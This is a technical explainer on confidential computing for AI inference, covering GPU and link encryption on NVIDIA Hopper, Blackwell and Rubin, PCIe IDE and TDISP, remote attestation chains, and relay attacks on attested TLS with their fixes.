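- IV, the initialization vector, is a 96-bit number that changes with every message.

GCM produces two unrelated ciphertexts when the virtual machine sends the same record twice, unlike the deterministic encryption of a server's DRAM. GCM also adds an integrity tag to each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag is wrong.

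The IV also prevents replays. Both sides count messages, and the receiver uses its own count as the IV instead of accepting one from the sender. If the host puts an old message back in the bounce buffer, the GPU checks it using the current count, and the tag doesn't match.

As a result, someone who records the server's memory bus learns less from the bounce buffer, which the host can read freely, than from the virtual machine's private memory. The whole system is no stronger, though, because the virtual machine holds the session keys. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

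GCM is insecure if the same key and IV encrypt two messages. The term E_K(IV, i) is then the same for both, so XORing the two ciphertexts cancels it and leaves the XOR of the two plaintexts. An attacker who knows one message can read the other. NVIDIA's software is meant to replace the key before the IVs run out.

Replacing keys also limits how much ciphertext an attacker can collect under any one key. However, NVIDIA (2025) states in its August release notes that key replacement did not yet work in confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs. It warns of the same limitation in a mode for several Hopper GPUs, where an attacker with full control of the host could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key. NVIDIA's workaround is to shut down the virtual machine and start it again, which creates new keys.

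Blackwell GPUs can in principle do without the bounce buffer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a method in which the hardware encrypts the PCIe connection and the GPU reads the virtual machine's private memory directly. The CPU and any PCIe switch between it and the GPU must also support this method. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for encrypting the connection in February 2026.

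### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

Data-center GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the GPU chip in the same package. Nertney writes in the 2023 white paper that Hopper GPUs do not encrypt this memory because NVIDIA considers memory inside the package safe from common physical tools such as interposers. An attacker can place an interposer between a server processor and its memory modules because the modules plug into the circuit board. Reaching the wires between a GPU and its HBM would require opening the package, which Gu and colleagues say would probably destroy the chip. On an H100, then, the firewall and the package protect the weights, the patient's record and the KV cache while they are in HBM.

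Published accounts disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, a performance study from ETH Zurich, write that the B100 adds encryption for both HBM and NVLink, the connection between GPUs. They cite no source for this and could not test it, since no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. Tinfoil (2026), which sells AI services built on confidential computing, writes that NVLink is encrypted from Blackwell onwards but HBM is not.

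NVIDIA's documents do not settle the question. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, updated for Blackwell in August 2025, no longer includes the 2023 statement about HBM. It lists NVLink encryption as a difference between Hopper and Blackwell but mentions no such difference for HBM. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a 2026 blog post about Blackwell, also mentions NVLink encryption but not HBM encryption.

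The 2025 white paper's reference to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories" is not evidence that Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. The same phrase appears in the 2023 version, which states elsewhere that the GPU's HBM is not encrypted.

The best clue is in the August 2025 release notes, which cover the Blackwell B200, which has HBM, and the Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, whose memory chips are outside the GPU's package. NVIDIA states that traffic between the GPU and its external memory is encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000, but makes no such statement for the B200. One would expect this if NVIDIA still encrypted memory only where an attacker could easily tap the wires.

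Tinfoil's account is therefore more likely to be right about the B200 and its successor, the B300. NVIDIA advertises NVLink encryption but not HBM encryption, and it would probably advertise both if these GPUs had both. Still, the omission is weak evidence, and NVIDIA has not explicitly said that HBM on these GPUs is unencrypted.

Even less information is available about Rubin. NVIDIA writes on its product page that the Vera Rubin NVL72 protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". This doesn't necessarily mean that the memory is encrypted, since the H100's firewall protects memory without encrypting it. Until NVIDIA is more specific, a hospital or model owner that uses Blackwell or Rubin GPUs with HBM should assume that its data is in that memory as plaintext.

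## How are the links between chips, servers and racks protected?

A large model is spread over several GPUs, and someone who taps the links between them may learn as much as someone who reads their memory. In tensor parallelism, a common way to divide the work, each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix. Suppose one step of the model multiplies the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 by the weights 5, 6, 7 and 8 and adds the products to get 70. A GPU with the weights 5 and 6 gets 17, and a second GPU with the weights 7 and 8 gets 53. They have to exchange these partial sums before either can continue. In a real model, the GPUs exchange thousands of such numbers at a time, in every layer.

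The partial sums are activations derived from the patient's record. The weights stay on the GPUs once loaded, so during inference a tap on this link threatens the hospital more directly than the model owner.

Data in a large AI system travels over PCIe between the processor and the GPUs in a server, over NVLink between the GPUs, and over a data-center network between the servers.

### IDE and TDISP

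With a bounce buffer, software encrypts the data before it reaches the PCIe link, which has no protection of its own. Two additions to the PCIe standard protect the link and make the bounce buffer unnecessary.

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) uses an encryption engine at each end of the connection, one in the device and one in the root port, where PCIe leaves the processor. AMD (2023) explains in a white paper that only these two ends hold the keys. A switch along the way still has to read enough of each packet to route it, but neither the switch nor someone tapping the wires can read the data or alter it unnoticed.

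IDE alone stops an interposer on the PCIe connection but not a malicious hypervisor, because the encryption ends at the processor, where the host's software runs. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) guards against the hypervisor by letting a confidential virtual machine check a device, accept it and give it direct access to private memory.

TDISP needs a security manager on the processor's side and another inside the device. On AMD servers, the processor's security manager is firmware on a small separate processor. AMD describes the following sequence:

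1. The host's software finds a device that supports TDISP and tells the processor's security manager to open an encrypted session with the device's. They use SPDM, the same protocol that NVIDIA's driver uses with the GPU. The host carries the messages but can't read them. The two managers agree on the IDE keys in this session.
2. The host configures the device and requests that the security manager assign it to the virtual machine. The device enters the Locked state. It now blocks changes to any setting that affects security, or goes into an Error state if one changes. It can't access memory yet.
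3. The virtual machine checks the device's certificates, which identify it and its manufacturer, and an attestation report with measurements of its firmware and configuration. It also checks a report of where the device's control registers should appear in memory. This exposes a hypervisor that has put the registers in the wrong order or substituted another device's.
4. If everything is correct, the virtual machine accepts the device. The security manager records the device's owner in a table that the hypervisor can't change, and the device enters the Run state.
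5. Each time the device reads or writes memory, the IOMMU (the unit that translates devices' memory addresses) looks up its owner in this table. It then checks the Reverse Map Table, just as the processor does when the virtual machine itself accesses memory.
6. When the virtual machine has finished with the device, or the host takes it back, the device must erase any private data before another customer can use it.

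Without the Locked state, a hypervisor could show the virtual machine a correct configuration and change it after the check. The host can still take the device away at any time, so TDISP does not guarantee availability.

TDISP would shorten the path of the hospital's prompt by letting the GPU read the tokens directly from the virtual machine's private memory. This would remove the shared bounce buffer, the extra copy and the software encryption. The memory controller would decrypt the tokens as they leave DRAM, the root port would encrypt them again for the link, and the GPU would decrypt them.

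The virtual machine also gets private access to the device's control registers, which might hide some of the command queue information that Gu and colleagues saw being sent in readable form.

TDISP requires the virtual machine to trust the GPU more. TDX and SEV-SNP limit a GPU to shared pages, which Nertney and Mandakolathur count as a protection because a malicious GPU then can't reach private memory. TDISP removes this limit for any device the virtual machine accepts, although the virtual machine still chooses which of its memory the device can reach.

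### Support from Intel, AMD and Arm

Intel's version of this technology is called TDX Connect, AMD's is called SEV-TIO, and Arm's is part of its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). AMD runs the processor's security manager as firmware on a coprocessor, while Intel and Arm run it as software in a protected mode of the main processor, according to *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025), the request that brought the first of this code into Linux.

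Linux could in principle install the IDE keys without a security manager. But the host's copy of Linux is outside the virtual machine's trusted computing base, so the virtual machine could not rely on those keys. Williams adds that only one of the processor architectures publishes a way for an operating system to install them.

Intel wrote in 2025 that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect and that the operating system software would probably follow later that year. It also wrote that NVIDIA planned to support the technology on Blackwell. In December, Intel published a security advisory about low-severity flaws in Xeon 6 processors with TDX Connect (Intel, 2025). In a 2023 white paper, AMD described design goals and warned that products may differ.

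Linux developers planned the work in four phases, which Kardashevskiy (2025), in *PCI/TSM*, lists in a set of patches for AMD's version:

| Phase | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Encryption of the PCIe link |
| 2 | Locking and accepting a device |
| 3 | Direct access to private memory |
| 4 | Full attestation of the device |

Williams's request, for Linux 6.19, contained phase 1 for AMD only. Kardashevskiy's next *PCI/TSM* patches, from February 2026, cover phase 2 and stop Linux from forcing accepted devices to use bounce buffers.

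Linux 6.19 did not include Intel's or Arm's code, though Williams expected both in the next release. Xu (2026) posted Intel's phase 1 patches, *PCI/TSM*, in March. They encrypt the link but do not yet let a virtual machine accept a device. Xu aimed for Linux 7.1 and called that target "quite aggressive". Intel's code probably missed it, because *coco/tdx-host*, a patch that lays groundwork for TDX Connect, was still under review in May, in its tenth version.

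The later phases also seem to have been slow. In the v7.2-rc5 branch of the Linux kernel, the change log for the central TDISP file, *drivers/pci/tsm.c*, shows no changes after November 2025, which suggests that standard Linux still could not complete the whole sequence at that point. This isn't conclusive, because the relevant code could be in other files and cloud providers often run their own modified versions of Linux.

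Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai provide more direct evidence in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (June 2026). They tested an AI server with Xeon 6 processors and eight B200 GPUs. Both chips are meant to support direct access, but the server still used bounce buffers, and they write that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for this combination. In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe direct access as an option for Blackwell but elsewhere place it "in the future".

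### NVLink on Hopper

TDISP covers PCIe devices, but GPUs exchange most of their data over NVLink, which is NVIDIA's own design. In the H100's basic confidential mode, each virtual machine gets one GPU, so there is no traffic between GPUs to protect.

For bigger models, NVIDIA offers Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. The host assigns all eight GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them to one confidential virtual machine. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs goes through encrypted bounce buffers, but NVIDIA states in its August 2025 release notes that NVLink traffic is not encrypted. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's announcement of general availability. This matters because the switches handle activations in plaintext.

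Protected PCIe therefore relies on keeping everyone else off the links. No other customer has a GPU on the same NVLink network, which can protect against software attacks but not against someone who taps the wires. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose NVLink data, and NVIDIA confirmed that it could.

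The reply gives practical reasons why such an attack would be hard. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it is probably difficult to get, though the reply acknowledges that this is an assumption. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles would stop a curious technician, but they are a weak defense against a well-funded attacker who can take a server apart and practice on another one. NVIDIA calls the mode an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

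### NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic. In a forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, NVIDIA says the encryption runs at close to the full speed of the link. A virtual machine can have up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption.

Eight Blackwell B200 GPUs can hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Asad and Grunseid found 183 GB of usable memory on each B200, or 1,464 GB on eight. The weights take up 1,000 GB, which leaves 464 GB for KV caches and other working data. A model with two trillion weights at the same precision would need more than one server.

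The feature became usable well after NVIDIA first described it. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper of August 2025 describes the eight-GPU mode, but the release notes from the same month list a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. A user in the forum thread reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and that they could find no public documentation. NVIDIA replied that a later release would add support. A user later confirmed in the thread that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the version 590 driver and full NVLink encryption.

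By 2026, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers Reference Architecture, a tested design for running AI services, listed the B200's multi-GPU mode as supported. In this mode, the host must assign all its GPUs to a single virtual machine, so two customers can't share an eight-GPU server. NVIDIA says the B300 also supports up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200 GPUs with confidential mode on and off. Turning it on reduced the bandwidth of transfers between GPUs by roughly 10 to 18%, as one would expect if the hardware was encrypting them. The mode also blocks multicast, in which a switch sends one GPU's data to several others at once, so software that uses multicast has to send the data another way.

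These tests show that the eight-GPU mode works and how much it affects speed. But Asad and Grunseid assumed the mode was secure, and a change in speed can't show which cipher the GPUs use, how they agree on keys or whether the encryption prevents replay attacks. Checking these points would require examining the signals on the wires or the design itself.

### A whole rack

The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the protected area from eight GPUs to a whole rack. In a technical overview, NVIDIA (2026) describes the data center, rather than a single GPU server, as the unit of computing.

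Protecting a whole rack takes more than encrypting additional links. One confidential virtual machine can control eight GPUs because they are all in one server. A rack contains many servers, each with its own operating system, so a job that uses all 72 of the rack's GPUs presumably needs many confidential virtual machines. These machines would have to verify one another before exchanging data, and a compromised one could expose the activations it receives from the others.

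| | Hopper, Protected PCIe | Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected together | 8 GPUs | Up to 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA |
| NVLink traffic | Plaintext | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| Availability | General, on H100 and H200 servers | On NVIDIA's 2026 support list for the B200 | Rack in production, but not on that list |
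| Tests by outsiders | Gu and colleagues studied only the single-GPU mode | Speed tests and a user's confirmation, but no security audit | None known |

The support list comes from the first general release of the reference architecture, and NVIDIA may have added Rubin since. But given Blackwell's delay, a customer should not assume that a rack in production already has a working confidential mode for all 72 GPUs.

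### Traffic between servers

Large AI systems usually move data between servers by remote direct memory access (RDMA). The network card reads the data directly from one GPU's memory and sends it to the other server, whose network card writes it into another GPU's memory, so the CPUs don't have to copy it. The August 2025 release notes list NVIDIA's version, GPUDirect RDMA, as incompatible with confidential mode.

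The GPU's firewall blocks PCIe devices, including the network card, from reading protected memory. If the firewall allowed access, the host-controlled card would receive plaintext.

The data must instead go through the confidential virtual machines at both ends. The first GPU encrypts it for the bounce buffer, and the virtual machine decrypts it, encrypts it again for the network and passes it to the network card. The second virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it for its own GPU, which decrypts it. That makes three encryptions and three decryptions, while ordinary RDMA needs none. Asad and Grunseid add that confidential virtual machines on their system couldn't use pinned memory. The operating system doesn't move this memory, and fast transfers normally rely on it.

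The detour is a particular problem for services that split each request between two groups of GPUs. One group processes the prompt and builds the KV cache, and the other uses the cache to generate the answer, so the whole cache has to move between the groups, often from one server to another.

A model with 80 layers that caches 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, needs about 328 KB per token, or 3.3 GB for a patient's file of 10,000 tokens. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted path between one GPU and the processor. At that speed, moving the cache off a single GPU would take a third of a second, not counting any delay from the network and the second server. Splitting the cache over several GPUs would shorten this. Asad and Grunseid did not test transfers between servers, so the actual delay is unknown. Leaving out the encryption would avoid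 the delay but expose the patient's file, since the prompt can be recovered from the cache.

If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, the virtual machine could accept the card as a trusted device, and Asad and Grunseid expect that direct transfers would become possible again. But IDE protects only the PCIe links inside each server, so the network card would also have to encrypt everything it sends over the network. The hospital would then depend on the card's hardware and firmware too.

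### Accelerators from other makers

NVIDIA appears to be the only maker of the main AI accelerators that offers a confidential mode on the chip itself, according to the blogger elsiejang1's survey of public documentation in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. At an October 2025 workshop, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and that it might be added to the roadmap if demand grew. The latest TPU at the time, TPUv7, did have secure boot and a hardware root of trust. In May 2024, Google DeepMind had listed TPUs with confidential computing among its highest-level security measures.

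Amazon's Nitro System isolates virtual machines and can attest to the software on a server before that software gets the key to a model's weights. But elsiejang1 found no sign that Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, encrypt their memory as part of a confidential mode.

Memory encryption is a poor test on its own, since the H100 doesn't encrypt its high-bandwidth memory. A better test is whether the chip can block the host from accessing its memory and prove to a remote user that it does. The chip needs a root of trust and secure boot for this, but they aren't sufficient.

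It is less clear how well AMD's Instinct GPUs protect data. elsiejang1 says they can work with SEV-TIO, but considers this weaker than NVIDIA's approach because the GPU has no TEE of its own. But AMD says TDISP requires a device to isolate a customer's data from the host's software and to erase it afterwards. An Instinct GPU that fully complied would therefore need much of the protection that elsiejang1 says is missing. AMD's white paper doesn't name any GPU that complies.

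These differences matter because AI companies often run the same model on several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, uses Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. If a company puts copies of its weights on all of them, an attacker can target the least protected copy. The company could keep its most sensitive models on chips with a confidential mode, but it would have fewer chips to run them on.

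## How can a remote user check what is running?

Attestation lets the hospital and the model owner check a server before they send it anything secret. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, defines three roles for this check in RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with what it should contain. The relying party, here the hospital or the model owner, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the machine.

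The evidence can take two routes. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends the evidence to the verifier and shows the result to relying parties. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes the background-check model in Cocos AI, a system for computing on several parties' data inside confidential virtual machines. The user's client program is both relying party and verifier, so no other company has to verify the evidence. Users can also leave verification to the chip makers, as CENSUS did in *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, an evaluation of Google Cloud servers with TDX processors and H100 GPUs that used verification services run by Intel and NVIDIA.

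### One complete check

Suppose the model owner wants to run its model on a rented server with a TDX processor and one H100. The encrypted weights are already on the server's disk, and the owner's key service holds the decryption key.

1. The key service sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Without a nonce, the host could replay genuine evidence from last month and hide a later change to the software.
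2. Software in the virtual machine generates a new key pair. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and gives the hash to the processor.
3. The processor's attestation system produces signed evidence, which Intel calls a quote. The quote contains the virtual machine's measurements, identifies the TDX module and includes the hash from step 2 in a 64-byte field called the report data.
4. The software sends the GPU a nonce too, and the GPU returns its own signed report.
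5. The verifier checks the signatures on both pieces of evidence, the certificates behind them and whether the manufacturers have revoked any of those certificates. It recomputes the hash from step 2. Then it compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The host carries this message but can't read it, because the private key is inside the virtual machine.
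7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU.

The hospital can make the same check and then send a patient's record instead of a key.

The relying party also needs rules for what it will accept. Cocos AI keeps these in a policy file that can specify a particular chip, the expected measurements and the oldest acceptable firmware version. The version matters because a processor whose firmware has a known flaw still produces genuine evidence. The policy should also reject a virtual machine in debug mode, because that mode lets the host inspect it.

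Whoever controls the key service can release the key to any machine. If the cloud provider runs the service, the model owner is trusting the provider again. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, who made a similar point about key management.

Software starts in stages, and the measurements have to cover all of them. TDX records the virtual machine's initial contents in one value and later stages in four registers. Software can't set a register directly. It can only add a new hash m to the old value R:

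R_new = SHA-384(R_old followed by m)

The virtual machine sends a log of everything it added, and the verifier repeats the calculation. If someone removes or reorders log entries, the final value doesn't match the signed one. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) uses such a log to catch a modified program that keeps the name of the approved one.

Attestation gives a remote user little information about what happens after start-up. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential virtual machines, describes attestation as a check of the workload's initial state. An attacker who later exploits a bug in the model server can take control without changing any measurement.

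### Intel's and NVIDIA's chains of trust

A signature is useful only if the verifier knows whose key made it. Intel's root certificate certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies a separate key for each processor, called the provisioning certification key (PCK). The PCK certifies another key, the attestation key, which signs the quotes. The attestation key belongs to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program running in an SGX enclave on the same machine.

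To keep the quoting enclave from signing a report that the host made up, the processor authenticates each virtual machine's report with a secret that never leaves the chip. The quoting enclave has the processor check that authentication before signing. The verifier then checks the chain of signatures from the quote up through the attestation key, the PCK and the intermediate authority to the root. Anyone who steals an attestation key can forge quotes, as researchers with physical access have done.

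NVIDIA's chain has five certificates, which Gu and colleagues extracted from an H100 and its driver:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key that checks the GPU's report |
| Device Identity | GPU | Identifies one particular GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | Belongs to the authority that signs device identities |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
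| Root | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | Anchors the chain |

The substitution prevents a compromised driver from supplying a false root and a chain of false certificates beneath it. The verifier also checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked. The host controls the network that carries this request, so the verifier has to treat a missing response as a failure.

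During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key signs the attestation report.

The report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware on the graphics card. The verifier uses these identifiers to download reference files from NVIDIA, checks the files' own certificate chain and compares the records with the values the files allow. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

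NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its keys, supplies the reference values and runs the revocation service. A successful check shows that a genuine GPU is running firmware NVIDIA has approved, but outsiders can't examine most of that firmware for flaws.

### Matching the processor to the GPU

Two valid reports may come from two different servers. A dishonest operator could connect the hospital's virtual machine to a GPU with confidential mode off and send the hospital a report from a properly configured GPU elsewhere. A shared nonce would not expose this, because it shows only that both reports are recent.

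In NVIDIA's design, the GPU verifier can run inside the virtual machine and request the attestation report from the GPU with which the driver already shares session keys. The report then describes the GPU that the virtual machine is using.

The remote user now depends on the virtual machine's software to make this check, so the processor's measurement has to cover both the verifier and the code that rejects a GPU if it fails. If the model owner supplied a virtual machine without that code, the processor would still correctly sign a measurement of it, and the hospital would notice the omission only if it knew which software the measurement corresponded to.

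The virtual machine can also put a hash of the GPU's report into the processor's report data. The processor's signature then covers both reports, and the remote user can check the GPU's report independently. But the processor signs any value the software gives it, so the user still needs to know that the software took the report from the right GPU.

### Matching the connection to the machine

The hospital's connection normally uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. A TLS certificate identifies the server, and attestation describes the machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that both can be valid but belong to different endpoints. The hospital could check evidence from a genuine confidential virtual machine but send its records to an ordinary server.

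If the evidence contains only the hospital's nonce, a malicious host can answer the hospital's connection on its own server and forward the nonce to a genuine virtual machine. The host then passes the fresh, valid evidence it receives to the hospital. This relay attack works without breaking the hardware.

Putting the server's public key in the report data prevents this simple version. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* explains that a substituted server would have a different key, so the hash would not match. If the host only forwards the encrypted traffic, the keys and the readable data stay inside the virtual machine.

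Cocos AI used this method during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. For every connection, its server generated a new key pair, hashed the public key with the client's 64-byte nonce and put the resulting evidence in its TLS certificate. But the evidence was tied to the server's key pair, not to the secret the two sides agreed on for that connection. An attacker who stole the private key during the handshake could present the genuine certificate and complete the handshake in the server's place.

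Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, reported that this weakness was widespread. The message, to the IETF's TLS mailing list, summarizes work by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet. They modelled the handshakes in ProVerif, a tool that assumes the ciphers themselves are sound and searches for sequences of messages that break a protocol. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*, a later draft submitted to the IETF, list seven ways of binding the evidence:

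| Value in the evidence | Known use |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design |
| Client's attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated design |
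| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | An earlier IETF draft |

Every TLS client sends a random value called the TLS nonce, whether or not it uses attestation. An attestation nonce is a separate challenge. Both sides compute a value called the early exporter before they have agreed on a secret. In the type of handshake that Sardar and his co-authors modelled, anyone who sees the client's first message can compute this value.

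None of the seven methods stopped relaying. The analysis defines three levels of binding: to the secret the two sides agree on, to the keys that protect the handshake, and to the keys that protect the application's data. All seven methods failed the first level and therefore the other two, because each level implies the ones before it.

For methods that include the server's public key, this result assumes that the attacker has the private key. The finding led to CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. An attacker must first extract the key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor executes instructions, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) leaves out this condition,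 which makes the attack seem easier than it is.

Cocos AI generates a new key for each connection, so the attacker has to extract it while the client waits, which is a serious obstacle. An attacker who can read keys from a virtual machine may also be able to read patient records there. But a private key is only a few dozen bytes, so an attack too slow to copy the records might still obtain it. The attacker also needs to break into only one genuine machine running the approved software, and it doesn't have to be the one the hospital meant to use.

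Keys can also be weak from the start. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make an instruction for generating random numbers return poor values while reporting success. A virtual machine that relied on it might create a TLS key that others could guess. The attestation would still be valid, because the firmware signs the report data without checking how the software made the key.

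In a diversion attack, the host sends the hospital to a different genuine machine that runs the same software. The measurements match and the connection ends inside a TEE, but an attacker may have physical possession of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that this is dangerous only if the attacker can physically attack that machine, and proposes evidence of which organization owns it. A policy can instead list the permitted chips, but the relying party needs a list it can trust, and participants in the IETF discussions have asked where it would come from.

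### Fixes and replies

In February 2026, Cocos AI acknowledged the problem, which affected every version from 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. No patch existed when the CVE was published in March. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes the fix in version 0.9.0. The client and server first complete an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake. The client then sends a nonce, and both sides use a TLS function called an exporter to compute a value from the nonce and the connection's secrets. The server hashes this value together with its public key and puts the result in the report data.

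The Diffie-Hellman example with p = 23 and g = 5 shows why this stops a relay. Suppose the hospital's secret number is 4, the attacker's is 3 and the virtual machine's is 6. The hospital and the attacker then arrive at a shared secret of 18, while the attacker and the virtual machine arrive at a shared secret of 6. The hospital expects evidence that depends on 18, but the virtual machine's evidence depends on 6, so the hospital rejects the connection. If the attacker instead forwarded the hospital's and the virtual machine's public numbers unchanged, the evidence would match, but the attacker wouldn't know the shared secret and couldn't read the traffic.

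The fix works even if the attacker has the server's private signing key, as long as the software in the virtual machine has not been compromised. It does not stop an attacker from diverting the client to another genuine machine. The client also has to hold back its data until the attestation succeeds, because the encrypted connection opens before then. *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* notes the practical advantage that a server can accept ordinary TLS clients alongside those that ask for attestation.

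Other projects responded differently. The Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived its prototype in July. Privasys, another developer, archived its old code in September and moved attestation to after the handshake. Edgeless Systems acknowledged in a July advisory that Contrast was susceptible to relay attacks. In November, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast vulnerable, along with Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. According to Sardar, the firm had not used formal methods.

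Sardar and colleagues counted 20 published CVEs and 39 published advisories by late November. These totals are a poor measure of the binding problem because they include flaws in unrelated functions, such as key storage and data parsing. Some of the flaws affect other parts of attestation. For example, one critical advisory concerns Veraison, open-source software for verifying evidence. A relying party that uses a faulty verifier may accept the wrong machine.

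In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) replied for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. Van Lare argues that the hardware and attestation itself remain sound, and recommends checking each machine first, then giving it a secret and using that secret to set up the connection, much like the key release described above. But if the secret is sent encrypted with a key that an attacker has stolen, the attacker gets the secret too. Van Lare also overstates the protection by writing that this method makes diversion impossible. A genuine machine in the wrong place, running the approved software, would pass the check and receive the secret unless the policy excluded it.

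The IETF has no finished standard for combining attestation with TLS. By mid-September, its working group had adopted only one document, on use cases and security goals, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page. Two competing protocol designs were still individual proposals. One performs attestation during the handshake and can repeat it later, while the other performs it only after the handshake. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), also an individual proposal, describes an overall architecture.

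An earlier handshake design was withdrawn in July. Sardar and colleagues say its successor is still vulnerable to relay attacks because the successor's binding contains no shared secret. Sardar co-authored a competing design, so he is not neutral, but developers who archived or replaced their code have accepted the basic finding.

### What a matching hash means

If all these checks succeed, the hospital knows that a program with a certain hash is running in a certain kind of machine, but not what the program does. The processor would also sign the hash of a program that copies every prompt to the model owner. Someone therefore has to examine the source code and confirm that building it produces the measured program.

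Reproducible builds make the second step possible. Compiling the same source code twice often produces two different programs, because the tools may record the time, directory names or the order in which they processed the source files. Developers can keep these details constant so that anyone who compiles the published source with the same tools gets an identical program. An outside expert can then read the code, build it and compare the program's hash with the one in the attestation. This comparison doesn't detect a malicious compiler, because everyone who uses that compiler gets the same bad program.

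AI software is hard to check completely. Much of CUDA is closed source, so outsiders can't rebuild it. They can check that the virtual machine contains the same CUDA files that NVIDIA distributes, but they have to trust NVIDIA about what those files do. A model owner may also want to keep its own serving code secret. An independent auditor could inspect that code and sign a statement giving its hash, but the hospital would then have to trust the auditor.

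Reference values also change constantly. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* explains that one boot measurement can combine several components, so an update to any of them changes the result. A fleet with three firmware versions, four kernels and five releases of the model server could have 60 combinations. A hospital is unlikely to review each one. If the hospital instead accepts any hash that the service provider signs, the provider can sign a version that records the hospital's prompts and use it only for that hospital.

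A transparency log makes such a special version visible. The log is a public list of hashes that the provider can add to but can't remove from unnoticed. The hospital's software connects only if the measured hash is on the list. The provider could still add the special version, but its hash would stay on the list, where outsiders could find it and ask for the code behind it.

The hospital can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole list. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, which it signs. With eight entries, a proof that the third is included consists of three hashes: the fourth entry's, the combined hash of the first two and the combined hash of the last four. The hospital combines these with the third entry's hash and checks that the result matches the signed value. For a million entries, a proof needs about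 20 hashes. Similar proofs show that a newer list still contains everything in an older one.

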